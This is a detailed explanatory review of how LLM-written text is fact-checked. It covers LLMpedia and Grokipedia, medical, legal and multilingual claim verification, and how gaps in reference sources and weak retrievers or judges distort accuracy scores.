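The refuted share also varied between two checks of the same model. Before the main run, Saeed and Razniewski compared several ways of prompting GPT-5-mini, using 500 articles for each. With the settings they chose for the main run, the judge labelled 89.5% of claims supported, 4.5% refuted and 6.0% insufficient. The refuted share was almost four times the 1.2% in the later random sample. The subjects may have differed, but the main run's refuted share was only 1.1% even for subjects two links from Bush, where most claims had support. The refuted share is a weak basis for conclusions about accuracy because it changes this much with the same model and settings.

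In the same trial, asking for more reasoning lowered precision among settled claims from 94.7% to 90.7%, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to speculative detail. Reasoning improved recall in the short-answer test by Calderon and colleagues, but in a long article it may also give the model more chances to guess.

### Other models and Grokipedia

Saeed and Razniewski repeated the exercise with two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model wrote about 120,000 articles starting from Bush, which the researchers compared with GPT-5-mini's first 120,000. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three collections. The researchers sampled 1,000 of these shared subjects and 1,000 subjects from each model's own collection. Wikipedia had pages on 94% of the sampled shared subjects and on 71% to 72% of the others.

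| Model | Shared subjects: supported | Shared subjects: refuted among settled claims | Own subjects: supported | Own subjects: refuted among settled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 1.5% | 78.6% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 3.9% | 77.6% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.1% | 4.8% | 64.5% | 5.9% |

All three models' shares of supported claims fell by 8 to 15 points on their own subjects, while their shares of refuted claims rose by about a point or less. Saeed and Razniewski see this as further evidence that the models remain accurate beyond well-documented subjects.

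At least some claims labelled insufficient are probably errors, and their number depends on the model. The judge checked all three models against the same Wikipedia pages, yet Llama's supported share was 9.5 points below GPT-5-mini's, and refuted claims account for only a few points of that gap. Missing text cannot explain the rest by itself, because the pages were identical. Llama either wrote more true but obscure details or invented more. Invention seems more likely, since Wikipedia also contradicted Llama's claims more often.

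A variation in the 500-article trial supports this. When GPT-5-mini first wrote a list of facts about each subject and kept only those it rated at least 75% certain, the share of insufficient claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4%, and the share of refuted claims fell from 4.5% to 3.6%. This confidence filter may have removed some obscure truths along with guesses, but it probably wouldn't have removed so many insufficient claims if they had all been solid knowledge.

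The researchers also compared *LLMpedia* with Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in 2025. They chose 1,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles whose subjects Grokipedia also covers, had GPT-5-mini write about the same subjects, and checked up to ten claims from each version.

| Encyclopedia and evidence | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMpedia, against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
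| Grokipedia, against Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| LLMpedia, against selected websites | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Grokipedia, against selected websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |

*LLMpedia* had a higher share of supported claims than Grokipedia, although its wording was much less similar to Wikipedia's. xAI has not disclosed how it produces Grokipedia, but traces of search commands in some articles suggest that it retrieves text from the web. It could then add true details that Wikipedia lacks. This may be why *LLMpedia*'s lead in supported claims shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.9 when the evidence comes from other websites instead of Wikipedia.

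Grokipedia's refuted share was more than twice as high with both kinds of evidence, which is harder to attribute to gaps in coverage. Saeed and Razniewski found articles that confused people with the same name, including one that blended three men called Martin Schmidt. The comparison used some of Wikipedia's most heavily edited pages, so it is weak evidence about rare subjects. But it does show that more than a tenth of a model's claims can go unsettled even where the source is strongest.

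### Whether the model stays accurate

A steady refuted share does not establish steady accuracy, because it depends on two things at once. Let $p$ be the model's true accuracy, as before, and let $k$ be the share of its false claims that the judge labels refuted. If no true claims receive that label, the refuted share is

$$r = (1-p)\,k$$

If false claims become more common while Wikipedia contradicts a smaller share of them, $r$ can stay the same. The table shows four combinations that would each produce the results at the sixth link, with 56% of claims supported and 1% refuted, if the judge accepted no false claims.

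| True accuracy at the sixth link | True claims that the check confirms | False claims that it refutes |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 58% | 33% |
| 90% | 62% | 10% |
| 80% | 70% | 5% |
| 64% | 88% | 3% |

The published shares fit both rows. The top row matches Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model is still accurate but Wikipedia confirms far fewer of its true claims. In the bottom row, Wikipedia confirms true claims about as often as it would at the second link if the model were 97% accurate there, and errors account for nearly all of the fall in support.

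A reasonable argument supports the top row. A page that gives a person's birth year confirms a correct year and contradicts a wrong one. Confirmations and contradictions should therefore become rarer together as pages get shorter, and any decline in accuracy should raise the ratio of contradictions to confirmations. From the second link to the sixth, the ratio of refuted to supported claims rose from 1.3% to 1.8%. If the model was 97% accurate at the second link, it would be about 96% accurate at the sixth.

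The results are worse for precision, which Saeed and Razniewski calculate for each article and then average. This gives more weight to claims on thin pages. By this measure, refuted claims rose from 1.3% to 3.5% of settled claims, and the same reasoning would put accuracy at the sixth link at about 92%. With 102 articles, either figure could be quite inaccurate.

The results for subjects without a Wikipedia page also support Saeed and Razniewski's interpretation. Using the selected websites, the judge found support for 57.6% of claims about these subjects. The published totals imply a figure of about 56% for subjects with a Wikipedia page. If the model had mostly invented its articles on the more obscure subjects, the figure for that group would probably be much lower.

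But the argument from birth years doesn't extend to invented prizes or teaching posts, which pages seldom contradict. If the model mainly gets dates wrong for well-known people and invents prizes and posts for obscure ones, the number of contradictions will fall faster than the number of confirmations. More of the model's errors then go undetected with the shorter biography, and accuracy could be far below 92%. Saeed and Razniewski don't measure whether the mix of errors changes in this way.

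Invented subjects are another problem. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, used a similar chain of prompts to extract facts from GPT-4o-mini. For 17% of the subjects, a check against search results could not verify that they existed. Some were plainly made up, such as a series of fictional characters that included "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

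In *LLMpedia*, a subject like this would have no Wikipedia page and probably no usable web page, so it would drop out of both scores. In the random sample, 122 of the 1,000 subjects had neither. Many may be real people or places with little written about them online, but if some are invented, whole articles of false claims are missing from the refuted share.

The group's other results make it harder to assume near-perfect accuracy. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) extracted 100 million short statements from GPT-4.1. A manual check of 100 statements found 75% correct and 14% incorrect. An automatic check of 1,000, using web search, found 75.5% correct and 19.5% incorrect. Most of the rest were too garbled to judge. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) examined the same collection in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* and named hallucination and inconsistency among its major problems.

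These figures come from a different model, and from short database entries instead of articles. Checkers may also have marked some true statements incorrect because they could not confirm them. Even so, 14% is more than ten times the refuted share in *LLMpedia*. The results also depend heavily on which labels the judge can choose. When Hu and colleagues allowed "plausible" as a label for GPT-4o-mini's statements, the judge rated 61% plausible, 31% true and 7% false. They warn that evidence against a claim about a rare subject is as hard to find as evidence for it.

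### Evidence that would settle the question

The share of claims rated insufficient that are actually true is missing. At the sixth link, 56% of claims were rated supported and 43% insufficient, so true accuracy depends almost entirely on that share.

| Insufficient claims that are true | Resulting accuracy at the sixth link |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 57% | 81% |
| 95% | 97% |

Min and colleagues found the 10% rate in their audit, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found the 57% rate among the undecidable claims in *FactBench*. Neither rate can be applied directly to GPT-5-mini, because both come from other models and other kinds of text. For GPT-5-mini to be 97% accurate at the sixth link, about 95% of its unsettled claims would have to be true. The formula for the true share of unsupported claims shows that this is possible for a strong model, but confirming it for GPT-5-mini would require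 direct evidence.

The best evidence would be a larger version of that first audit. Researchers could draw 200 insufficient claims from articles two links away and 200 from articles six links away, then have people look for the answers in books, newspaper archives and specialist databases. With 200 claims from each group, they could estimate the true share to within about seven percentage points, and accuracy at the sixth link to within about three. The fact-checkers should not know which group a claim came from, and they should report separately the claims they could not resolve. They should also examine the subjects with no usable page, first checking whether each subject exists.

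Researchers could measure $k$ more cheaply by planting errors in articles on popular and obscure subjects and counting how many the judge labels refuted. The errors would have to resemble those that models make, including awards the subject never won as well as wrong dates. If the judge caught a third of the errors both near the starting subject and at the sixth link, the steady refuted share would be good evidence of steady accuracy. If it still caught a third near the starting subject but only a twentieth at the sixth link, accuracy at the sixth link would be about 80%.

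Testing a model only on facts recorded in an independent database avoids the problem of missing pages, as in the comparison of river lengths with Wikidata. Such a test can show whether the model gets worse on those facts, but not how often it adds invented details, such as a prize the subject never won.

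## Scoring claims in specialist fields

Min and colleagues tried their method on one subject other than people. They asked ChatGPT to summarise ten research papers in language technology and checked the claims against the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in that field. They judged 66.2% of the claims to be supported, while their automatic method gave 73.6%. The difference between the two figures is about as large as it was for ChatGPT's biographies, so they concluded that the method can work outside biography, but stressed that the trial was small.

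Coverage is also easy for summaries of papers, because the Anthology contains the paper each claim describes. Many specialist claims can't be checked against a single document. Checking whether a drug is safe in pregnancy may require several trials and a guideline, the answer may depend on the dose, and the full papers may be behind a paywall.

### Wikipedia or the medical literature

Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, ran the same software on four sets of health claims already labelled true or false, and changed only the source. The sources included English Wikipedia and 20.6 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. For each claim, the software picked ten documents, then ten sentences from those documents. A small language model then labelled the claim supported or refuted, with no option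 for insufficient evidence.

The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of true claims that the software confirmed, and the second is the percentage of false claims that it accepted. Both follow from the published precision and recall for searches by meaning. The last column shows the results when the software received the evidence supplied with each dataset.

| Claims | PubMed | Wikipedia | Supplied evidence |
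|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings (SciFact) | 80 / 55 | 84 / 73 | 88 / 48 |
| Research questions (PubMedQA) | 84 / 69 | 79 / 60 | 80 / 45 |
| Everyday health questions (HealthFC) | 85 / 82 | 93 / 80 | 83 / 33 |
| Health claims on Twitter (CoVERT) | 77 / 74 | 87 / 71 | 86 / 62 |

Vladika and Matthes recommend PubMed for technical claims and Wikipedia for popular ones. Three of the four rows fit that advice, and the fourth, PubMedQA, fits it only when the retriever matches keywords instead of meaning. But neither source did well. With PubMed, the software accepted 82% of the false everyday claims and 85% of the true ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them. With the supplied evidence, it accepted only 33% of the false ones. Most of the difficulty on these questions was therefore in finding the right evidence.

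Medical experts had labelled one of the everyday claims, that regular vitamin C prevents colds, as refuted. The retriever picked a sentence from Wikipedia reporting that, according to a Cochrane review, a gram or more a day does not prevent colds in the general population, and the software correctly labelled the claim refuted. (Cochrane pools the results of many trials.) When the retriever searched PubMed, it picked a sentence, also from a Cochrane review, about vitamin C making colds shorter and milder, and the software labelled the claim supported. PubMed held a suitable document, but the retriever chose a passage about treating colds when the claim was about preventing them.

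Wikipedia did worse than PubMed on the claim that macrolides, a class of antibiotics, protect against heart attacks. Given a PubMed review that linked these drugs to a higher risk, the software refuted the claim. Given a Wikipedia passage that only described the drugs' chemical structure, it wrongly labelled the claim supported. Here a coverage gap would have raised a score, because the software had to choose one of the two labels.

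### The same answers against a doctor and a library

Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, took 300 medical questions from a Reddit forum on which verified doctors reply. A large Llama model rewrote each reply, explaining difficult terms and adding sympathy, with instructions not to change the advice. The researchers split the rewritten answers into claims and had the same judge check them twice. Against the doctor's original reply, 93% of the claims were supported. Against passages from PubMed abstracts, textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference work, only 63% were. (The researchers had dropped Wikipedia from this collection because the retriever kept finding plots of medical television dramas.)

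The doctor's reply did not support about 7% of the claims, and the medical collection did not support about 37%. So at least 30% of the claims had support in the doctor's reply but not in the collection, which is roughly four in five of the claims the collection did not support. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues say the judge rejected true claims mainly because of missing passages.

Only part of the 30-point difference comes from medical facts that the collection lacks. Doctors' replies also contain remarks such as "I spoke with your doctor", which no textbook could confirm. In a hand check of three answers, about 6 of 39 claims were such remarks. If that rate held throughout, they could explain about half of the difference. Forum doctors can also be wrong, so agreement with their replies is weaker evidence than agreement with a guideline.

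Some claims can be checked only against sources that aren't public. *VeriFact* (2025) checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's health record, the only place where most of the summaries' claims could appear.

### How many unsupported sentences clinicians accepted

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, compared a similar checker with clinicians. They used MedExpert, a set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health in which clinicians had marked the errors, and focused on a subset that five clinicians had rechecked. For each claim, the retriever searched 30.3 million medical passages and gave ten to the judge, GPT-5.4. The judge could label the claim supported, refuted, ambiguous (if the passages conflicted) or no evidence.

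The published percentages imply the counts below. A sentence appears in the first row that applies to any of its claims.

| Judge's label | Sentences | With an error marked by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 39 | 22 |
| No evidence | 38 | 14 |
| Ambiguous | 25 | 12 |
| Supported throughout | not given | 38 |

Clinicians had marked no error in 24 of the 38 "no evidence" sentences, or 63%. Counting missing evidence as error would wrongly penalise those 24, but ignoring all 38 sentences would miss 14 real errors, almost two thirds as many as the judge found by refutation. Both approaches would also miss the 38 errors in sentences that the judge had approved.

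A "no evidence" label can result from a failed search as well as from a gap in the collection. When the same judge checked the same claims against the same collection, it gave that label to 26% of claims with MedCPT, a widely used medical retriever, and to 8% with Qwen3, a general one. Most of the apparent gaps with MedCPT were therefore search failures.

Searching more widely did not catch more errors either. Of the 86 sentences with marked errors, the judge refuted 22 when it used the collection, 15 when the researchers replaced the collection with Google results, and 13 with Google Scholar. The researchers also found false statements on reputable medical sites. The number of errors caught varied among the six judges they tried, but none caught more than 35%.

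### When the evidence fits only part of the claim

A passage on the right subject may still not settle a claim. Huang, Dai and colleagues give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, checked against a passage that gives the dose as 5–10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The judge has to assume a weight and decide whether the passage applies to adults. Another claim is that elderly patients need a lower dose of some drug. One passage may link age to declining liver function and another may link declining liver function to lower doses, but neither states the conclusion. A judge that looks for a single supporting passage will answer "insufficient", although the two passages together support the claim.

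*SciFact-Open* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2022) took 279 claims from SciFact and searched for evidence in 500,000 abstracts, up from about 5,000 in the original collection. Experts could not check every abstract by hand, so they read 732 pairs of claims and abstracts that four models had selected as the most likely evidence. They found 251 new pairs in which the abstract supported or refuted the claim, in addition to the 209 already known, so more than half of the resulting 460 pairs had been missing from the original set.

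Specialist literature also has many subjects that few papers cover, and new evidence went mostly to claims on popular subjects. Half of all the evidence concerned 34 of the 279 claims, and a claim about a particular enzyme in mice with a rare type of tumour gained none.

The experts examined 206 pairs of claims and abstracts more closely. In 91 of them (44%), the abstract was broader or narrower than the claim, or only on a related topic. For example, according to one abstract, women with gynaecological cancer lived longer when treated at teaching hospitals. Annotators labelled this as support for the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care. A judge that requires evidence for the whole claim would call the abstract insufficient.

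The larger collection also contained conflicting evidence for 16 of the 81 claims with at least two relevant abstracts. Most of the relevant abstracts refute the claim that alcohol lowers cancer risk, but one suggests that it may lower the risk of thyroid cancer. A checker that accepts any supporting passage could therefore mark the claim as supported. Counting the abstracts on each side does not reliably solve this, because several papers may report the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models give such repeated evidence too much weight.

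Sometimes the extractor creates the mismatch. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues describe a reply saying that a doctor might recommend a specialist if the patient's tests were uncommon. FActScore's extractor turned the condition into a statement that the tests were rare. In the three answers checked by hand, 19% of the claims from this extractor were usable, compared with 72% from one designed for medical text. For the same answers in the medical collection, the share of supported claims ranged from 45% to 63% depending on the extractor.

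A claim can also become too easy to confirm when the extractor drops its conditions. "The dose is safe" will match many passages if "for adults without kidney disease" is missing. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) gives the judge the patient's question along with the claim to show which patient the claim is about. The judge is instructed not to treat the question as evidence.

Outdated passages are harder to fix, because medical advice changes and the collection that Huang, Dai and colleagues used does not record when its passages were published. Checking against an old guideline may make an answer that follows the new one look false and an outdated answer look well supported.

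### Legal databases

In law, the official text of a statute is a nearly complete source for what it says. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) counts a cited statute as correct only if its name, number and content all match a reference copy. This check catches invented statutes but not real ones that are irrelevant to the question, so the paper scores relevance separately.

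This second kind of error is common. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial-style research tools, which search legal texts before answering. The tools' most common error was citing a genuine source that did not support the answer.

A legal claim can also match its source word for word and still be wrong today. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) labels 6,294 everyday-language claims, built from summaries of 3,299 US Supreme Court cases, as supported, refuted or overruled. An overruled claim rests on a decision the Court later overturned. An ordinary fact-checker that found only the older case would label such a claim supported.

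GPT-4o labelled 60.0% of the 500 test claims correctly from memory and 57.4% with web search. The difference of 13 claims is too small to show that searching does harm. The model also cited slightly fewer of the expected cases when it searched, partly because it sometimes found cases outside the researchers' list, which earned no credit even if they were relevant.

The database contains no statutes, so a claim keeps its old label even if Congress has changed the law since the decision. It also doesn't cover state courts or other countries. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal check must also establish the jurisdiction, the date, the standing of the source and whether it fits the procedure at hand, since a passage can support every word of a claim and still fail on all four.

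### What experts miss

Experts can supply the conditions and background that a passage leaves out. For *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 484 people from 32 fields wrote 2,177 questions from their own work and then evaluated models' answers to them, so the person judging an answer knew what the question meant. But even an expert can overlook an error in a long answer, and two experts may disagree about whether something is an error.

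Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, measured both problems in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers read the answers section by section, and GPT-5 then also looked for errors. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections, nearly all of them disputed, to medical experts and to professional fact-checkers.

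Measured against the medical experts' decisions, a single first reader found only 21% of the errors. GPT-5 found 71%, and 90% of the errors it reported were real. If the researchers had instead kept only the sections on which all the first readers agreed, six errors would have remained, and GPT-5's precision would have appeared to be 2%. The medical experts saw GPT-5's comments before making their final decisions, which may have swayed some of them, but hardly enough to explain so large a difference.

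The medical experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the disputed sections. In 18%, only the medical expert saw an error, and in 9%, only the fact-checker did. Two medical experts agreed 81% of the time, and two fact-checkers 67%. Agreement would probably be higher for ordinary sections, because the researchers had selected contentious ones.

Cecil and Freedman also re-examined part of MedExpert. Medical experts confirmed 78% of the errors that GPT-5 reported but the original clinicians had not marked. These experts used a broader definition of error than the clinicians had. Some of the errors were minor, such as a statement about stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in pregnancy. Others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the test. Some of the 24 sentences that the clinicians had passed despite "no evidence" may therefore contain errors, so 63% is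 best read as an upper estimate of how many were sound.

In 12% of their judgements, the medical experts said they needed to do more research before deciding. Experts therefore need a third label too, along with time to look up the claim and a record of the evidence they used.

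## Scoring text in languages other than English

The language of a text limits the available evidence as much as its field does. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, count 273 million speakers of Bengali and 41 million of Polish, yet Polish Wikipedia has 1.6 million pages and Bengali Wikipedia has 154,000. Software for extracting, retrieving and judging claims also tends to work less well in Bengali than in English, and the model that wrote the text may know less or write worse in Bengali. Any of these problems can cause a low score.

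An evaluator who has to score a Bengali biography can choose among four methods.

| Method | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Check the Bengali text against Bengali Wikipedia | No translation errors | Short or missing pages, weaker software |
| Translate the text and check it against English Wikipedia | The largest edition, the best software | Translation errors, gaps on local subjects |
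| Translate both the text and the Bengali page into English | The software works in English | The page still omits the same facts |
| Search the web | The widest source | More false claims accepted |

*Multi-FAct* (2024), an early study of nine languages, translated biographies into English. Later work found that the choice of scoring method can change a score by about 35 points.

### Biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

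Vu, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore*, had GPT-4 and Gemini Pro 1.0 write biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. Native speakers labelled the same claims using several different sources, which makes the study the best evidence on how the source and the software distort a score. Both models are almost three years old, so the results are of little use for judging how accurate current models are.

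For this comparison, the researchers used 32 biographies per language, covering local and international figures, some well known and some not. Native speakers judged each claim using Wikipedia in their own language, then English Wikipedia, then the whole internet. The researchers treated the labels based on the whole internet as correct. Their automatic check retrieved eight passages from the person's page in the language of the biography and used Gemini Pro to judge each claim.

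The table gives the supported share of the claims.

| Biographies | Automatic check, Wikipedia page | People, Wikipedia page | People, internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 72.8% | 88.4% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 73.7% | 81.9% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 53.0% | 61.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemini, Spanish | 63.3% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Gemini, Arabic | 56.4% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Gemini, Bengali | 43.8% | 57.8% | 82.0% |

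By the automatic score, GPT-4 was 20 points less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish, but the difference disappeared when people with internet access checked the text. By the same automatic score, GPT-4 was slightly more accurate in Arabic than in Spanish, but people with internet access found it seven points less accurate in Arabic. Gemini was almost 14 points less accurate in Arabic than in Spanish.

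The three columns make it possible to divide the Bengali shortfall between the source and the software:

$$97.5 - 53.0 = (97.5 - 61.2) + (61.2 - 53.0) = 36.3 + 8.2$$

In Bengali, 36.3 points of the shortfall come from claims that people could support from the internet but not from the Bengali page. The other 8.2 points come from the retriever and the judge. In Spanish, the page accounts for 8.9 points and the retriever and judge for 15.6. A better retriever and judge would therefore recover most of the Spanish shortfall but less than a fifth of the Bengali one.

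The 8.2 points are the net result of disagreements in both directions. The software agreed with the people who used the same Bengali page on only 71% of GPT-4's claims. Together with the two averages, this implies that for about 19% of all claims, people found support but the software rejected the claim, and for about 11%, the software accepted the claim but people found no support. Nearly all of that 11% must have been true, since only 0.2% of all claims were both false and accepted by the software. Either the people overlooked some evidence, or the judge drew on its own memory.

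Vu and colleagues also published the errors of the automatic check, measured against the internet labels. For GPT-4's Bengali biographies, 52.8% of the claims were true and accepted, 44.7% true and rejected, 0.2% false and accepted, and 2.3% false and rejected. The confirmation rate $c$ and the true share of unsupported claims $t$ follow directly:

$$c = \frac{52.8}{52.8 + 44.7} \approx 0.54 \qquad t = \frac{44.7}{44.7 + 2.3} \approx 0.95$$

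| Biographies | True claims confirmed (c) | Unsupported claims that are true (t) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 0.74 | 93% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.78 | 76% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 0.54 | 95% |
| Gemini, Spanish | 0.73 | 62% |
| Gemini, Arabic | 0.75 | 41% |
| Gemini, Bengali | 0.53 | 69% |

Treating the unsupported claims in GPT-4's Bengali text as hallucinations would have been wrong 19 times out of 20. In each language, the confirmation rate is almost the same for GPT-4 and Gemini, which suggests that it depends mainly on the source and the software. The share of unsupported claims that are true varies much more between the models, because Gemini made more errors.

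### What the equal scores leave out

The sample had only 32 biographies, and their subjects differed from one language to the next. In the researchers' larger set of 100 requests per language, people who checked GPT-4's claims against a single Bengali page found support for 72% of them, compared with 61% in the smaller sample. Using the Bengali page may therefore lower a score by much less than 36 points when the biographies are of different people.

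In the larger set, GPT-4 declined 27 of the 100 requests in Spanish and wrote one irrelevant biography. In Bengali, it declined only 3 but wrote 29 irrelevant biographies. The score covers only relevant biographies, so the irrelevant ones do not lower it. The claims in the relevant biographies were about as accurate in Bengali as in Spanish, but there were fewer of them, averaging 46 per biography compared with 81.

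Some of the paper's figures conflict. In one table, labels based on a Bengali page agree with the internet labels on 90.4% of GPT-4's claims. That is impossible, because about 60% of the claims are supported according to the Bengali page and 97.5% according to the internet, so the labels must differ on at least 37% of them. Another table gives the agreement as 62.7%, which is consistent with those rates.

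### Native-language or English Wikipedia

The better Wikipedia edition for checking a biography depends on the person. In the study by Vu and colleagues, Spanish Wikipedia agreed more closely with the internet labels for well-known people from Spain and Latin America, while English Wikipedia agreed more closely for lesser-known international figures. Arabic Wikipedia was better for well-known people from the Arab world, and English Wikipedia was better for international figures. For Bengali biographies, English Wikipedia was better in every group, although it was less reliable for local people than for international figures.

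When people could search all of Bengali Wikipedia instead of one page, the share of GPT-4's claims that were supported rose by only 0.4 points. The same change added 3.3 points in Spanish and 5.0 in Arabic. Most of the facts missing from the Bengali pages were apparently missing from the rest of Bengali Wikipedia too.

Chataigner and colleagues compared the two sources across 19 languages. They had six open models, with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, write biographies of 485 people who had a Wikipedia page in all 19. A small Mistral model extracted the claims and judged them. The researchers checked each answer against Wikipedia in its own language, then translated it and checked it against English Wikipedia. In a third test, they wrote the request in English but asked for a biography in the other language.

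| Language group | Own-language Wikipedia | English Wikipedia | Request in English, English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.3% | 71.8% | 73.7% |
| High-resource (such as French and Japanese) | 58.5% | 69.3% | 70.2% |
| Medium-resource (such as Arabic and Hindi) | 47.8% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| Low-resource (such as Bengali and Swahili) | 44.4% | 47.6% | 56.9% |

The groups reflect how much text in each language appears in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The first two columns score the same answers, so any difference between them must come from the source, the translation or the software. The high-resource group scored 12 points below English when checked against own-language pages, but only 2.5 points below when checked against English Wikipedia. Most of the 12-point gap therefore came from the scoring rather than the models' answers.

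The low-resource group gives the opposite result. Its gap to English was 26 points with own-language pages and 24 with English Wikipedia, so thin native-language pages can't explain the gap that remains. Poor translation could explain part of it, but these models probably made more errors in Bengali, Tamil and Swahili. The last column supports this, since writing the request in English raised the low-resource score by nine points with the same source. The models seem to have contained knowledge that they didn't use when the request was in the other language.

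The scores need some caution because the researchers discarded answers in the wrong language, which left few in Malay and Javanese, and the answers they kept could differ between the last two columns. Their formula also penalises very short answers, and models wrote fewer claims in low-resource languages. Still, the contrast with the Bengali biographies by GPT-4 is plausible, since a strong model can be accurate in a language where smaller models are not. A score based on Bengali pages alone could not reliably show that difference.

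English Wikipedia has its own gaps. Chataigner and colleagues took summaries of 485 people from other Wikipedia editions, translated them into English and checked them against the English edition's summaries. The English summaries scored 90% to 100% against themselves, and the translated ones scored much lower. Some of the translated summaries may contain errors, but others must contain true details that the English ones omit. The test also favoured English Wikipedia, because many of the people were American.

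### Weaker software in the same pipeline

Errors can begin when a model extracts claims from the text. Vu and colleagues counted 0.25 errors per sentence when GPT-3.5 extracted claims from Spanish, and 0.58 from Bengali. GPT-4 made fewer, with 0.08 in Spanish and 0.14 in Bengali. The most harmful errors change the meaning of the original, for example by naming the wrong football club. GPT-3.5 made 19 of these in 175 Bengali sentences and none in 192 Spanish ones. A factuality check would then count the extractor's error against a correct sentence.

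To test retrieval separately, the researchers translated English claims and their source pages into eight languages, so that every version of a page contained the same information. One retriever that matches passages by meaning found 68% of the relevant passages in English, 63% in Arabic and 51% in Bengali. The score for BM25, an older method that matches words, fell only from 67% in English to 62% in Bengali. Newer retrievers may do better, but word matching is a sensible baseline for any language in which nobody has tested them.

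*AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for ten African languages. People translated 93 World Health Organization health documents into all ten. The researchers then scored how well software ranked the right sentences within a single document, with 1 as a perfect score. The best score was 0.79 in English, while the best average for the African languages was 0.41. Coverage cannot explain the difference, because the evidence was present in every language. On culture and news articles written in the African languages, BM25 had the best average, 0.54.

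Combining several languages in one collection can also make relevant documents harder to find. When software had to find them in every language, not just the language of the claim, its scores fell by roughly 50% to 70%. Adding English pages to a Yoruba collection may therefore help little unless the software also searches with an English translation of the claim.

Some evidence is lost before retrieval, when software converts a page to plain text and removes its tables and fact boxes. Vu and colleagues examined 180 cases in which the Gemini judge disagreed with native speakers, and in 32 of them the evidence had been lost this way. In another 33 the retriever had missed the evidence, and in 33 more the judge had misread it. One Arabic claim concerned a marriage to Queen Suthida of Thailand, which the page gave only in its fact box. In the fact-checking test by Shen and colleagues, leaving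 out fact boxes and tables lowered the share of evidence found among the top five results from 0.83 to 0.71. Keeping them is an easy improvement in any language.

The judge may also understand a passage less well when it is not in English. da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave five models the same articles in 18 languages, with the questions and answers always in English. The articles came from a religious publisher whose human translators work in all these languages. Answers based on text in the 16 target languages scored 17% lower than answers based on the English text, and the drop was generally larger for languages with fewer digital resources.

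Scarce training data explains less of that loss than it may appear to. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.061 between English and Portuguese, a well-resourced language they used as a baseline, and by only another 0.016 on average for the 16 other languages. The scoring method may have exaggerated the difference from English, because it counted words shared with an English reference answer. A model reading the English article could copy the expected words, while a model reading Swahili had to choose its own. In a separate comparison, human judges who had a preference chose the answer from the better-resourced language 62% of the time, so wording probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

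### Judges that accept too much or refute too little

A judge model without reference passages may be more likely to accept false statements in a language it handles poorly. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tested this with statements from South African government websites in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. Half of the 3,500 statements in each language were true. The rest each contained one planted error, such as a wrong department or deadline, which was the same in every language. Four models with 8 billion to 12 billion parameters had to identify the false statements without reference passages.

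In the South African languages, the models missed 22% of the errors they had caught in English but wrongly rejected only 5% of the true statements they had accepted in English. A model that judged this way would raise the score of a text in isiZulu, while gaps in the reference source would lower it. The two effects could offset each other and produce a score that looks ordinary.

The models improved when they received up to five relevant facts in the same language. Ralethe and Buys report that this reduced the gap to English by 59% on average, but their published scores imply a reduction of about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. They describe the retrieval as idealised, so a working system would probably gain less. Still, part of the weakness was clearly a lack of knowledge rather than an inability to read the language.

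A strong judge model can hide gaps in a reference source by using its own knowledge to accept claims that the source omits. When Vu and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4 as the judge of GPT-4's Bengali biographies, the score rose from 53.0% to 91.7% with the same Wikipedia pages. In 100 of 180 disagreements with native speakers, GPT-4 had accepted a claim that was true but absent from the page. The new score was much closer to the 97.5% that people found when they checked claims using the internet, but it no longer measured how many claims Bengali Wikipedia supports.

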